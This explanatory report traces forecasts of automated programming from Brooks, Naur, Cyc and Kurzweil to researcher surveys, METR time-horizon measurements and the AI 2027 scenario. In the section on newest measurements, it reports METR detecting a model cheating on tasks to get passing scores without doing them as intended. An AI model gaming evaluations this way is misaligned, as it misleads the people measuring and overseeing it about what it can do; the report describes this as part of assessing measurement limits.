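Fred Brooks, a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina, first published "No Silver Bullet" in 1986. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement in software productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He distinguished the essential difficulties of software, which come from the interlocking data, rules and special cases of the thing being built, from accidental difficulties, which come from the way people currently build it, such as awkward languages and slow computers.

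In the tax example, remembering where the machine keeps p is an accidental difficulty, which Fortran removed. Deciding whether the tax applies to delivery charges is an essential difficulty, because someone has to decide it whatever language the program is written in. Brooks considered specifying, designing and testing the ideas behind a program the hard part of building software. He argued that much of the complexity is arbitrary, because software has to conform to laws, institutions and other programs that different people designed at different times.

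If accidental work takes up a fraction f of the total, removing all of it leaves 1 − f, so a tool that removes only accidental work can multiply productivity by at most 1/(1 − f). Removing half the total work doubles productivity, removing three-quarters quadruples it, and removing nine-tenths raises it tenfold. By IBM's 1954 estimates, coding and debugging usually took more than three-quarters of the elapsed time, so eliminating them would have made the work more than four times as fast. Brooks reported that most observers credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain. He believed that by the 1980s the conceptual work took most of the time, in which case removing everything else would less than double productivity.

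The same arithmetic applies to coding agents. Suppose the shoe-shop programmer works 40 hours a week, 16 of them writing code and 24 deciding what to build, designing it and checking it. If a model writes all the code instantly, the same work takes her 24 hours, so she is about 1.7 times as fast. If she needs 4 extra hours to read the model's code, the work takes 28 hours and she is about 1.4 times as fast. Machines then write all her new code, but she is only about 40% more productive. The software forecast can therefore come true for new code while Brooks's cap also holds, and measured speed gains can be far smaller than one might expect from the share of code that machines write.

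Brooks's prediction covered the decade ending in 1996, so coding agents can't refute it, but they can test the reasoning behind it. That reasoning is weakest in assuming that essential work stays at human speed. Essential work can't be removed from the problem, but it doesn't have to be done by a person. When an agent chooses how to organise the data or finds a special case that the programmer forgot, it does some of the essential work. If the shoe-shop programmer's agent also halves her 24 hours of essential work, the total falls to 16 hours (12 plus 4), and the gain is 2.5 times.

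Faster coding can speed up the essential work in another way. Brooks argued that clients don't know what they want until they have tried some versions of the product, so he recommended rapid prototypes. The café owner found the double-booking problem by using a working page. If each new version takes ten minutes instead of two weeks, he can discover in an afternoon what used to take months.

Brooks also thought buying software was often better than building it. In 1960, he wrote, the buyer of a two-million-dollar computer felt able to spend $250,000 on a custom payroll program. By the 1980s, buyers of $50,000 machines had to adapt their payroll procedures to the packages on sale. Coding agents may partly reverse the shift to packaged software, because a café can now afford a page that fits its own tables.

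*Sixty-five years of "no more programmers"* takes a position close to Brooks's. Its author accepts that machines now write code in a way no earlier tool managed, but considers writing code a "chore" and deciding exactly what a program should do the real job. In this view, each wave of tools has automated a chore and left the deciding to people. In the author's own work, the coding agent is most valuable when it asks for assumptions and reasons before building anything.

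The essay is right that somebody has to be responsible for what a program does. Its claim that nobody has automated deciding is too strong, because an agent working from a loose request makes dozens of decisions that the user never sees. Most are small and the user would probably accept them. We don't know how many of the larger ones people will continue to make, and we can't infer it from 65 years of tools that made no decisions.

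### Naur: the theory in the programmer's head

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur raised a different objection in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how the program relates to the world, which he called a theory, and that the code and its documentation are by-products. A programmer who has the theory can explain what each part of the program corresponds to in the world and why it is the way it is, and can see how to change it when the world changes.

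One of Naur's examples was a compiler that one group wrote and another wanted to extend. The second group had the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the first. Even so, it proposed extensions that would have spoiled the design, and the first group saw at once that the existing structure allowed simpler solutions. Other programmers later took over without that guidance, and their additions gradually ruined the structure. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, and that newcomers can't rebuild the theory from documents alone.

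Naur's argument concerns what happens to a program after it is made, whereas Brooks's cap is on the time it takes to make one. Agents make useful changes to unfamiliar code every day, though they often begin a session with no information about the project except what they can read. If Naur were entirely right, they should do badly at this. They can search every file before each edit, which few people would have the patience to do, and pre-training has already given them the general ideas on which most programs rely. A good part of what Naur called theory therefore seems to be recoverable from text.

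The reasons for particular choices are harder to recover. Suppose the café owner mentions to his agent that the cleaner needs 15 minutes between sittings, and the agent changes the booking length from 90 minutes to 105. A year later he asks for more bookings per evening. A new session finds the odd figure of 105 and shortens it to 90. The change passes every test, but the next Saturday's customers arrive at dirty tables. A comment would have prevented this, and agents can write comments more diligently than most programmers. Naur would reply that nobody can write down every reason, because people don't know in advance which ones will matter.

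His argument also applies to people who use agents. When the shoe-shop programmer wrote all her own lines, she built the theory as she went. If she merges 80 lines that she has only skimmed, she may understand her own checkout page little better than a newcomer would. If software contains no human-written code, perhaps no person ever held the theory, and any later change depends on what the agents can work out from the files.

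## Cyc and Kurzweil: two earlier routes to machines that know more than people

Naur doubted that programmers could write down everything they know about a program. In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down a much larger body of knowledge, the common sense that nearly all adults share but hardly ever put into words. He expected that a computer with enough of this knowledge could learn the rest by reading, and would eventually make discoveries of its own.

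In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar prediction on quite different grounds, mainly that computation was getting steadily cheaper. He wrote in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that by 2029 computers would have read all available literature and would be creating significant knowledge with little or no human help. BT's entry about machine knowledge is a single line, but Lenat and Kurzweil both gave arguments, so we can check which steps held up.

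### Lenat and Feigenbaum's thresholds

Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) argued in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that expertise comes mostly from knowing a lot about a subject, and only a little from clever general methods of reasoning. Edward Feigenbaum had helped build Dendral, a program that works out a molecule's structure from laboratory measurements. In one problem, the molecule was C₂₀H₄₃N, and geometry alone allowed about 42.9 million ways to arrange its atoms. Rules about how many bonds each atom can form cut that to 14.7 million, and further chemical knowledge cut it to 1.07 million. Rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left a single candidate. A computer 43 million times as fast could have searched all the original structures in the same time, but asking chemists for their rules was easier.

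They described three thresholds for any task. Below the first, a program lacks the knowledge even to state the problem. At the second, it performs like a typical practitioner, and at the third, it also handles nearly all the rare cases. They thought that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules would make a program competent at many narrow jobs, and that as many again would take it most of the way to full expertise.

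A program of that kind can still fail absurdly outside its field. Lenat and Feigenbaum gave the example of a skin-disease program that is given a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. Even a person who knew nothing about rust would avoid this mistake, because everybody knows cars don't catch diseases. They concluded that a machine needs a very broad base of ordinary knowledge to fall back on.

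The plan for Cyc had three stages. People would first type in a broad base of knowledge. Once the program knew enough, it would learn faster by reading. When it reached the frontier of human knowledge, it would have to do its own research.

They expected the typing to take about a decade, $50 million and 200 person-years of work. Reading would take roughly another decade and produce a system with human-level breadth and depth of knowledge by about 2007, counting from the paper's publication. They spread the whole programme over three decades, so it would end in 2017, the year in which BT's 2001 edition forecast that machine knowledge would exceed human knowledge. The paper also suggests that people might carry out the programme "this century", which doesn't fit a three-decade schedule starting in 1987.

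The budget depended on how many concepts a person has, and several rough estimates came out near a million. An encyclopedia with 30,000 articles and 30 concepts per article gives 900,000. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky assumed that people store four new things an hour until adulthood, which gives 800,000 over 200,000 hours. Lenat and Feigenbaum noted that counting the brain's neurons and synapses, as Kurzweil's argument does at the start, gives a far larger figure, but they set it aside because nobody knew how synapses store memories.

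Lenat and Feigenbaum said they had overwhelming evidence that difficult problems require specific knowledge, moderate evidence for the three stages, and only suggestive evidence for the dates. In the profile *Doug Lenat*, Lenat advised people to take any 2–10% chance to dramatically affect how the world works. A project with those odds can be worth starting even though it will probably fail.

### How Cyc gets from a first step to a smile

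Cyc's staff went through encyclopedia articles looking for facts the writers had assumed readers knew. An article might explain that a furnace consumes coke, a fuel made from coal, to turn ore into metal, but not that the metal must be worth more than the coke or the ore, because readers can work that out. The staff entered the missing fact in the most general form they could, such as "the products of commercial processes are more valuable than their inputs".

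*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gave another example, in which someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" refers to the horse because barns don't have heads. If "head" were changed to "roof", "its" would refer to the barn. The staff extracted rules from such sentences, like "animals have heads" and "an animal keeps the same head all its life".

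They wrote each rule in a logical language. The rule that people love their children looks roughly like this:

(∀x)(∀y)((is-a(x, Person) ∧ parent(x, y)) ⇒ loves(x, y))

The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∧ means "and", and ⇒ means "implies". Suppose someone tells the system that a person is watching their daughter take her first step, and asks whether that person is smiling. The system can combine a handful of rules:

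1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so the parent loves her.
2. Someone who sees an event knows who did what, so the parent knows she has taken her first step.
3. A first step is a significant accomplishment.
4. People are happy when they find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the parent is smiling.

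To conclude that the parent is smiling, the program assumes the parent isn't and derives a contradiction. It can print the whole chain of reasoning as its explanation. Since each rule holds only most of the time, the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. Lenat and Marcus acknowledged that long chains can go wrong. If each step is right 99% of the time and the exceptions are independent, an argument of 100 steps, a length Cyc often reached, would be right only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

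The Cyc team also had trouble with speed. The team began with a general method that could in principle draw any conclusion from any set of rules. Around 2013 they quietly switched it off, after it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row that other methods had failed to answer. By then Cyc relied on many specialised reasoners, and by 2023 it had more than 1,100. One stores chains of locations in advance, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way instead of working through city, state, country and planet.

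Cyc's knowledge is hard to count because the system can infer facts that nobody entered. Its staff entered tens of millions of statements, but a few steps of reasoning can produce trillions of trillions more, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. If every implied fact counts, Cyc held more knowledge than any person decades ago, though most of those facts were of little use. Questions that people want answered are therefore a better test of BT's knowledge forecast than a count of facts.

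### What Cyc cost and what people thought of it

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that 11 years and a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and about a million hand-made rules. The project had used half the labour that he and Feigenbaum had estimated but had reached only a tenth of the million concepts. They had thought that a system would need 20–50% of those million concepts before people could communicate with it easily.

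Lenat then moved the project into a company, Cycorp, which continued it for decades. Liu (2025), who studied the project's archives, estimated that it grew to about 30 million assertions, cost $200 million and took 2,000 person-years of work.

| | Estimate in 1987 | Cyc in 1995 | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, in person-years | 200 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Cost | $50 million | – | $200 million |
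| Concepts | Under 1 million | About 100,000 | – |
| Assertions | – | About 1 million | About 30 million |

Cyc took ten times as much labour and four times as much money as Lenat and Feigenbaum had estimated. A machine with human-level knowledge would have justified the overrun, but according to Liu, the breakthrough that Lenat kept predicting never came.

Cycorp did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a system for financial firms that spotted a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and Cyc contained the rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. The system was using common sense, but a programmer could have written that one rule into an ordinary fraud-detection program.

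Outside researchers were mostly unimpressed. In *CYC: A Case Study in Ontological Engineering*, the philosopher Jack Copeland found Cyc's solutions to old problems such as causality disappointing. Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, wrote that AI researchers generally regarded the project as "a very elaborate failure". He invited Cycorp to pick any task it liked and show Cyc doing it strikingly well. His complaint was partly about secrecy, since Cycorp published little that outsiders could test. Wolfram, who invented another large knowledge system, was kinder. In *Logic, Math and AI*, he called Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he had never managed to use it and thought it mainly showed that logic alone isn't enough.

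### Why Cyc never learned by reading

Lenat kept postponing the date when Cyc would switch from having knowledge typed in to learning by reading. In 1990 he expected the switch by 1995, and in 1995 he expected it within another ten years. In 2001 he thought Cyc would have 100 million assertions by 2007 and would have learned everything that people collectively know by about 2011. BT's editors similarly postponed their software date over the same period.

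Cyc could turn its own statements into stiff but readable English by filling in templates, but translating English into logic was difficult because it had to work out what the writer meant. One of Lenat and Feigenbaum's examples was "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", where only knowledge about statues and aeroplanes shows who was flying. They expected the typed-in knowledge to solve the problem once there was enough of it. Feigenbaum (2003) conceded 16 years later that programs still couldn't read and understand as well as a person. He wrote that researchers had good models of grammar but lagged on meaning.

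Machine reading also had to be accurate enough to save work. In 2006 Cycorp researchers tested a system that searched text for new facts and checked them against what Cyc already contained. Human reviewers found that about half of the resulting sentences were correct. If typing in a fact takes a person ten minutes, checking a proposed one takes four, and half the proposals are wrong, then each good fact takes eight minutes of checking, which is hardly better than typing. Skipping the checks would have been worse, because a false rule in a logical system can lead to any number of false conclusions. According to Lenat and Marcus, people at Cycorp were still checking every new rule by hand in 2023.

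Lenat could have replied that Cyc only needed more knowledge, but after 30 million assertions that claim had become hard to test. He and Feigenbaum wanted AI researchers to build programs that could prove them wrong. By that standard, the long wait is fairly strong evidence against the second stage of their plan.

Cyc's logical language may have been part of the problem. When a waiter mutters "great, another party of eight at closing time", a translator has to record that he isn't pleased, that eight people have just arrived, and perhaps that he wants a colleague to take the table. The language could express all of this, but a person or program had to recognize it first. Lenat and Marcus thought language models might do the translating, in which case the reading stage of Cyc's plan would depend on machines that had already learned by reading.

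### Kurzweil's calculation

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated how much computing a brain does and asked when a cheap computer would match it, rather than trying to list what people know.

Kurzweil assumed that the brain has 100 billion neurons with about 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections. If each connection performs 200 calculations a second, the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶. He estimated that about $2,000 of specialised chips could simulate 2 billion connection calculations a second in 1997, and he expected that capacity to double every year. Twenty-three doublings multiply it by about 8.4 million, to 1.7 × 10¹⁶, which is roughly level with the brain in 2020. He forecast that a $1,000 computer would match one brain in 2019 and 1,000 brains in 2029, since ten more doublings multiply capacity by 1,024.

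Kurzweil expected the doublings to continue because of what he called the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he traced the falling price of computation back to the machines that counted the 1890 US census. He argued that each technology eventually runs out of room for improvement and that the pressure to replace it produces the next one, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. The trend had continued through two world wars and the Great Depression, and he thought it would hold because engineers always use the latest technology to create the next.

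A rough estimate of the brain's computation is enough for this argument, because if the true figure is 1,000 times higher, yearly doubling makes up the difference in ten years. The doubling time matters much more. With a doubling every 18 months, the same 23 doublings would end in about 2031 instead of 2020. The price of computation did fall more slowly than Kurzweil expected. In 2020 Nvidia's RTX 3090 graphics card cost $1,499, roughly $1,000 in 1999 money, and performed about 36 trillion ordinary arithmetic operations a second, less than 1/500 of his figure for the brain.

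A computer as fast as a brain would still need the right software to acquire knowledge, and this is the harder step. Kurzweil knew this and named several possible sources for the software, including brain scans, neural networks and programs that evolve. He expected computers to read and understand text on their own by the 2010s, after which people could have them read the world's literature. A machine would then have an advantage over any person because it remembers accurately and can copy what it has learned to other machines.

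BT's forecasters left this step out. Kurzweil described how it might happen, but his price curve doesn't show how long the software would take to develop.

### Kurzweil's grades and other people's

Kurzweil checked his forecasts more thoroughly than BT did. His 1999 book contained 147 predictions for 2009, and in 2010 he graded all of them. He rated 115 (78%) entirely correct, 12 (8%) "essentially correct", 17 (12%) partially correct and 3 (2%) wrong. The 86% he reported combines the first two groups.

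Kurzweil graded his own predictions generously. He counted the prediction that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" as true because people carried music players and phones in their pockets and some wore iPods as pins. He defended a prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards by counting cameras and MP3 players as computers. He also counted predictions that were a few years late as essentially correct, arguing that his book had made them for decades rather than single years. He complained, fairly, about his critics, one of whom had listed three of his successes and five supposed failures and left out nearly all the rest.

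Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote reviews of AI forecasts with Sotala and others, had volunteers grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, which Armstrong had split into 172 statements. In the results he published in 2013, a little over 40% of the verdicts were true or weakly true, and a slightly larger share were false or weakly false. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and more than half of the verdicts were false, not counting those marked weakly false.

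The volunteers' figure for 2009 is about half of Kurzweil's own. That gap is smaller than the one between the strict and lenient scores for BT's 1995 predictions. Forty per cent is respectable for specific claims made ten years ahead, many of which would have sounded odd in 1999. The fall in accuracy for 2019 matters more for anyone deciding how much to trust the 2029 list. Many of the early predictions needed only smaller and cheaper devices, while more of the later ones needed people to change their habits or software to do something new.

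The 2029 prediction about reading and knowledge looks better than that record would suggest. Developers have already trained models on much of the public text on the internet, though "all available" literature would also include many books and papers that nobody has scanned or that publishers withhold. Machines have also begun to produce new knowledge, including proofs that no person had found. Kurzweil still has three years left. But he made hundreds of predictions, and people who credit him for this one now that language models have arrived are choosing it in hindsight.

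### Which argument came closer to language models

Computation was a better guide than hand-coded knowledge. Developers built language models by training large neural networks on text, not by typing in common sense rule by rule, and they used more computation than anyone could have afforded in 1987. Lenat and Feigenbaum had mocked the hope that larger networks would be enough, including "if only our neural net were big enough" in a list of wishes they did not expect to come true.

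They doubted it, arguing that a learner that knows very little can't learn much quickly because it can't tell which patterns matter. Lenat's earlier programs had made interesting discoveries in mathematics and then stopped producing new ones, which he blamed on their small stock of knowledge.

Judging by language models, Lenat seems to have been right that machines learn slowly, but wrong that the remedy was to enter knowledge by hand. A child may hear about 100 million words by adolescence. A model trained on ten trillion tokens starts with random weights and sees around 100,000 times as much text. This is a very inefficient way to learn, but the trend Kurzweil described made computation cheap enough to make it affordable, which removed the obstacle that had led Lenat to hand-entry.

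Kurzweil's choice of a $1,000 computer was less helpful. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so when such models arrived depended on how much companies were willing to spend as well as on chip prices. His trend also leaves out the supply of text, which the models needed for training. Someone in 1999 with a perfect forecast of chip prices still couldn't have deduced that training a machine to predict the next word would teach it to write programs.

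Both men expected a machine to understand language first and read the world's books afterwards. Lenat wanted to supply the understanding by hand, and Kurzweil expected it to come from brain research and better software. In language models, both happened at the same time. To predict that the wet head belongs to the horse, a model has to learn something about horses and barns, which it gets from millions of sentences whose writers never explained it. Cyc's staff were looking for the same unstated facts in the same kind of text.

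Lenat was right about how much background knowledge a machine would need. He and Feigenbaum saw that understanding an ordinary newspaper story takes an enormous amount of it, when many researchers hoped that better grammar or logic would be enough. Kurzweil assumes that a fast enough machine will acquire this knowledge along the way.

Cyc also had the advantage that a person can inspect every rule behind its answers, which is still not possible with language models. A model can give reasons, but they may not be what produced the answer. When Lenat and Marcus tested ChatGPT in 2023, it wrote that Romeo commits suicide at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. They proposed combining the two approaches. A logical system would flag any of a model's claims that it couldn't support, and people would question any logical conclusion that didn't resemble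 anything in existing text.

Mathematicians already use part of this idea when a model writes a proof in a formal language and a program called a proof checker verifies every step. This works because mathematics has exact definitions. Cyc's rules about parents and smiles have exceptions, so a checker could confirm that an answer follows from them even though the answer is wrong.

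## Expert surveys and trend lines that date automated programming, 2016 to 2026

Lenat and Kurzweil each gave their own dates. In 2016 Katja Grace of the forecasting project AI Impacts and her colleagues began asking hundreds of AI researchers for theirs, along with probabilities, which BT had never supplied. Since 2025 forecasters have also been able to extend a measured trend in the length of programming task that a model can finish. Survey respondents have tended to expect machines to outdo people at everything around the middle of the century, while the best-known forecasters who work from trends now expect machines to take over AI research in 2027.

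### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Each respondent gave three points for each question, such as a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 12 and 90% within 40. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50%.

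One of the 32 tasks was to write short, readable Python code for a simple algorithm such as quicksort, a standard sorting method. The machine would get only a description of a sorted list and some examples of quicksort at work. The 36 people who answered this question gave machines a 50% chance of doing it within 8.2 years, by the summer of 2024.

Grace's group repeated the survey in 2022, and in 2023 expanded it to six publication venues and 2,778 respondents. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) added harder programming tasks in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one, a machine uses a written specification to build a website that takes payments, with no further human input. In another, it downloads an open language model and fine-tunes it to score better on a benchmark. Respondents gave both tasks at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028. A task counted as feasible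 if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to.

People in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as researchers in general, although they are the most likely to see new systems before release.

### Which tasks machines have since done

OpenAI's Codex, released in 2021, could already write quicksort on request about three years before the median date, a modest miss for an eight-year forecast. This may not count under a strict reading of the question, which allowed only a description and examples, because Codex was trained on many copies of quicksort.

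By 2025 coding agents could build a small online shop with a working checkout, usually by connecting it to an established payment company. This also came about three years earlier than forecast, though the forecast looked only five years ahead. The question did require the payments to be secure, and it is risky to take customers' card details on a site that nobody has checked. Agents can now fine-tune language models too.

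The medians for mathematics missed by far more. In 2023 the median forecast was that a machine would take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #196*, credits the proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026 to Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge. The survey specified no human input after the machine received the list of problems, so the proof may not fully meet its definition, but Alpoge's part is unlikely to explain a 24-year gap.

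Some forecasts were too early and others too late. In 2016, researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee by early 2022, but in 2023 they still placed that in the future. Machines have beaten the forecasts mostly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as writing a proof or a program that has tests, because developers can then train a model on millions of its own attempts.

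### How wording changed the answers

Grace and her colleagues also asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do the same for every *occupation*.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
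| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In 2023, the forecast dates for machines doing every task better than people and for machines doing every occupation better than people were 69 years apart. The dates should be about the same, because an occupation consists of tasks. An accountant, for example, reconciles accounts and explains tax bills to worried clients, and machines that could do every such task better could do the whole job better.

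Grace and colleagues don't know why the questions about occupations and tasks got different answers. Before answering the occupations question, people had considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that are easy to miss when thinking about "every task". The most common category they named was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. Many AI researchers therefore expected machines to build a payment website within five years but thought that work like their own would be among the last automated.

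A smaller change in wording also affected the forecasts. In 2023, half the respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same probability curve, so they should agree. Grace and her colleagues average the two results because nobody knows which is more accurate, but any single date from these surveys depends on the decision to average.

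### A date of 2040 from Oak Ridge

In 2017 four researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, predicted that machines would write most of their own code by 2040 (Billings, McCaskey and colleagues, *Will humans even write code in 2040*). They thought that machine learning, language processing and code generation would improve together until they made this possible. Their prediction is very close to BT's, but its date is 23 to 27 years later.

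They also gave a reason people would want it. Scientific computers increasingly combine different kinds of processor, and a climate simulation tuned for one kind may need rewriting for the next. Nobody wants to write ten versions by hand. This is a good argument for demand, but people had needed automatic programming since Fortran without getting it. The technical half of the argument has held up better, since language models combine the ingredients the paper lists.

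The paper's "programming trends" are hard to extrapolate to a date without a scale to measure them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, provided one in 2025.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring a model by the length of the tasks it can do, with length meaning the time a skilled person needs. The method, which METR has since updated, works like this:

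1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically.
2. It pays skilled people to do most of the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For some tasks it uses estimates instead.
3. It runs the model several times on each task and records how often it succeeds.
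4. It fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time.
5. It finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. That is the model's time horizon.
6. It plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and calculates how long the horizon takes to double.

The curve has the form p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 2 hours and k = 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, 50% for a 2-hour task and 20% for an 8-hour task. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which in this example would be half an hour.

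A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though people often misread it as the time a model works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies from one 2-hour task to another, rather than being even on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

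The people METR times are also new to the code, as a freelancer would be. A change that takes a freelancer two hours might take the shoe-shop programmer only half an hour, because she knows her checkout page. A model with a 2-hour horizon could then have an even chance of doing half an hour of her work.

### What a change in the doubling time does to a date

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. They projected that within five years AI would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Later measurements showed faster growth, and a doubling time of about four months is now a common assumption. At that rate the horizon grows 8-fold a year, compared with about 3.3-fold at the seven-month rate.

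In May 2026, METR published a figure of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. A working year of about 2,000 hours is 125 times as long, or about seven doublings (2⁷ = 128). Seven doublings would take 49 months at the slower rate and 28 months at the faster one. The table shows the same calculation for two other targets, from the same starting point.

| Length of task | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
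|---|---|---|
| One month's work (167 hours) | April 2028 | June 2027 |
| One year's work (2,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | September 2028 |
| Three years' work (6,000 hours) | May 2031 | March 2029 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by 10 months for the nearest target and by more than two years for the furthest. There is good reason to doubt that either rate will hold that long. A post titled *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth even higher, at about 10-fold a year, but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, training that rewards successful attempts, and couldn't keep up that pace once it made up a large share of their computing budgets.

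### The newest measurements and their limits

Mythos Preview's figure was at the limit of what METR could measure. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The next difficulty was cheating, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with its usual agent program. R&D World reported that the model's horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the scoring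 rule alone could move a forecast by a year and a half.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised measurement that METR published on 20 November 2026. The new set includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker where the work needs judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A programmer deciding what a shop's checkout should do needs this kind of judgment, so the older trend covers only part of what the whole-project reading of BT's forecast requires.

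Even on the older tasks, a doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Technical choices also affect the longest horizons more. METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting and cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones.

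In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR's original tasks because none involved working with or against anyone else and very few carried a heavy penalty for mistakes. He also objects to the human completion times, which came from a small sample that he considers biased. METR has acknowledged most of the problems with the tasks.

If horizons double every four months, objections of this kind delay a date by only about 13 months, even if real work is so messy that a 16-hour horizon is worth only 1.6 hours. Slower growth would delay it more, as with Kurzweil's estimate of the brain. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that growth is slower in companies' own records. The length of research tasks that AI could do at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extensions of METR's trend implied. This record covers only four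 months at one company, and staff may hand over harder work as they come to trust a model. But these are real tasks, and forecasters ought to give them a lot of weight as the record grows.

### "AI 2027" and the superhuman coder

In April 2025, a month after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would soon write 90% of code, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*. This scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors, describes month by month how AI might develop. In it, an AI company has a "superhuman coder" by early 2027, a system that can do the coding of the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Such systems speed up AI research and lead to superintelligence within the year.

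The forecasters estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive by extending METR's trend to the length of task they thought such a system would need to handle. They then added time for what the benchmark leaves out, such as working in a large, untidy codebase. They also thought each doubling of task length might take less time than the one before, because a system that can plan a year-long project may need few new skills to plan a two-year one.

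That last assumption has a large effect. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. Seven of them take about 21 months instead of 28. An infinite number of them would take 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite by then. With a 5% reduction, that would take 80 months.

A researcher at METR made this a main criticism of the group's later model. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing the parameter for this effect could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049, and the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value. FutureSearch (2025), which co-authored the original forecast, also had doubts and had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive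 as the other forecasters expected.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measured progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65% of the pace predicted in their AI 2027 scenario. They later raised that estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of spanning 2027.

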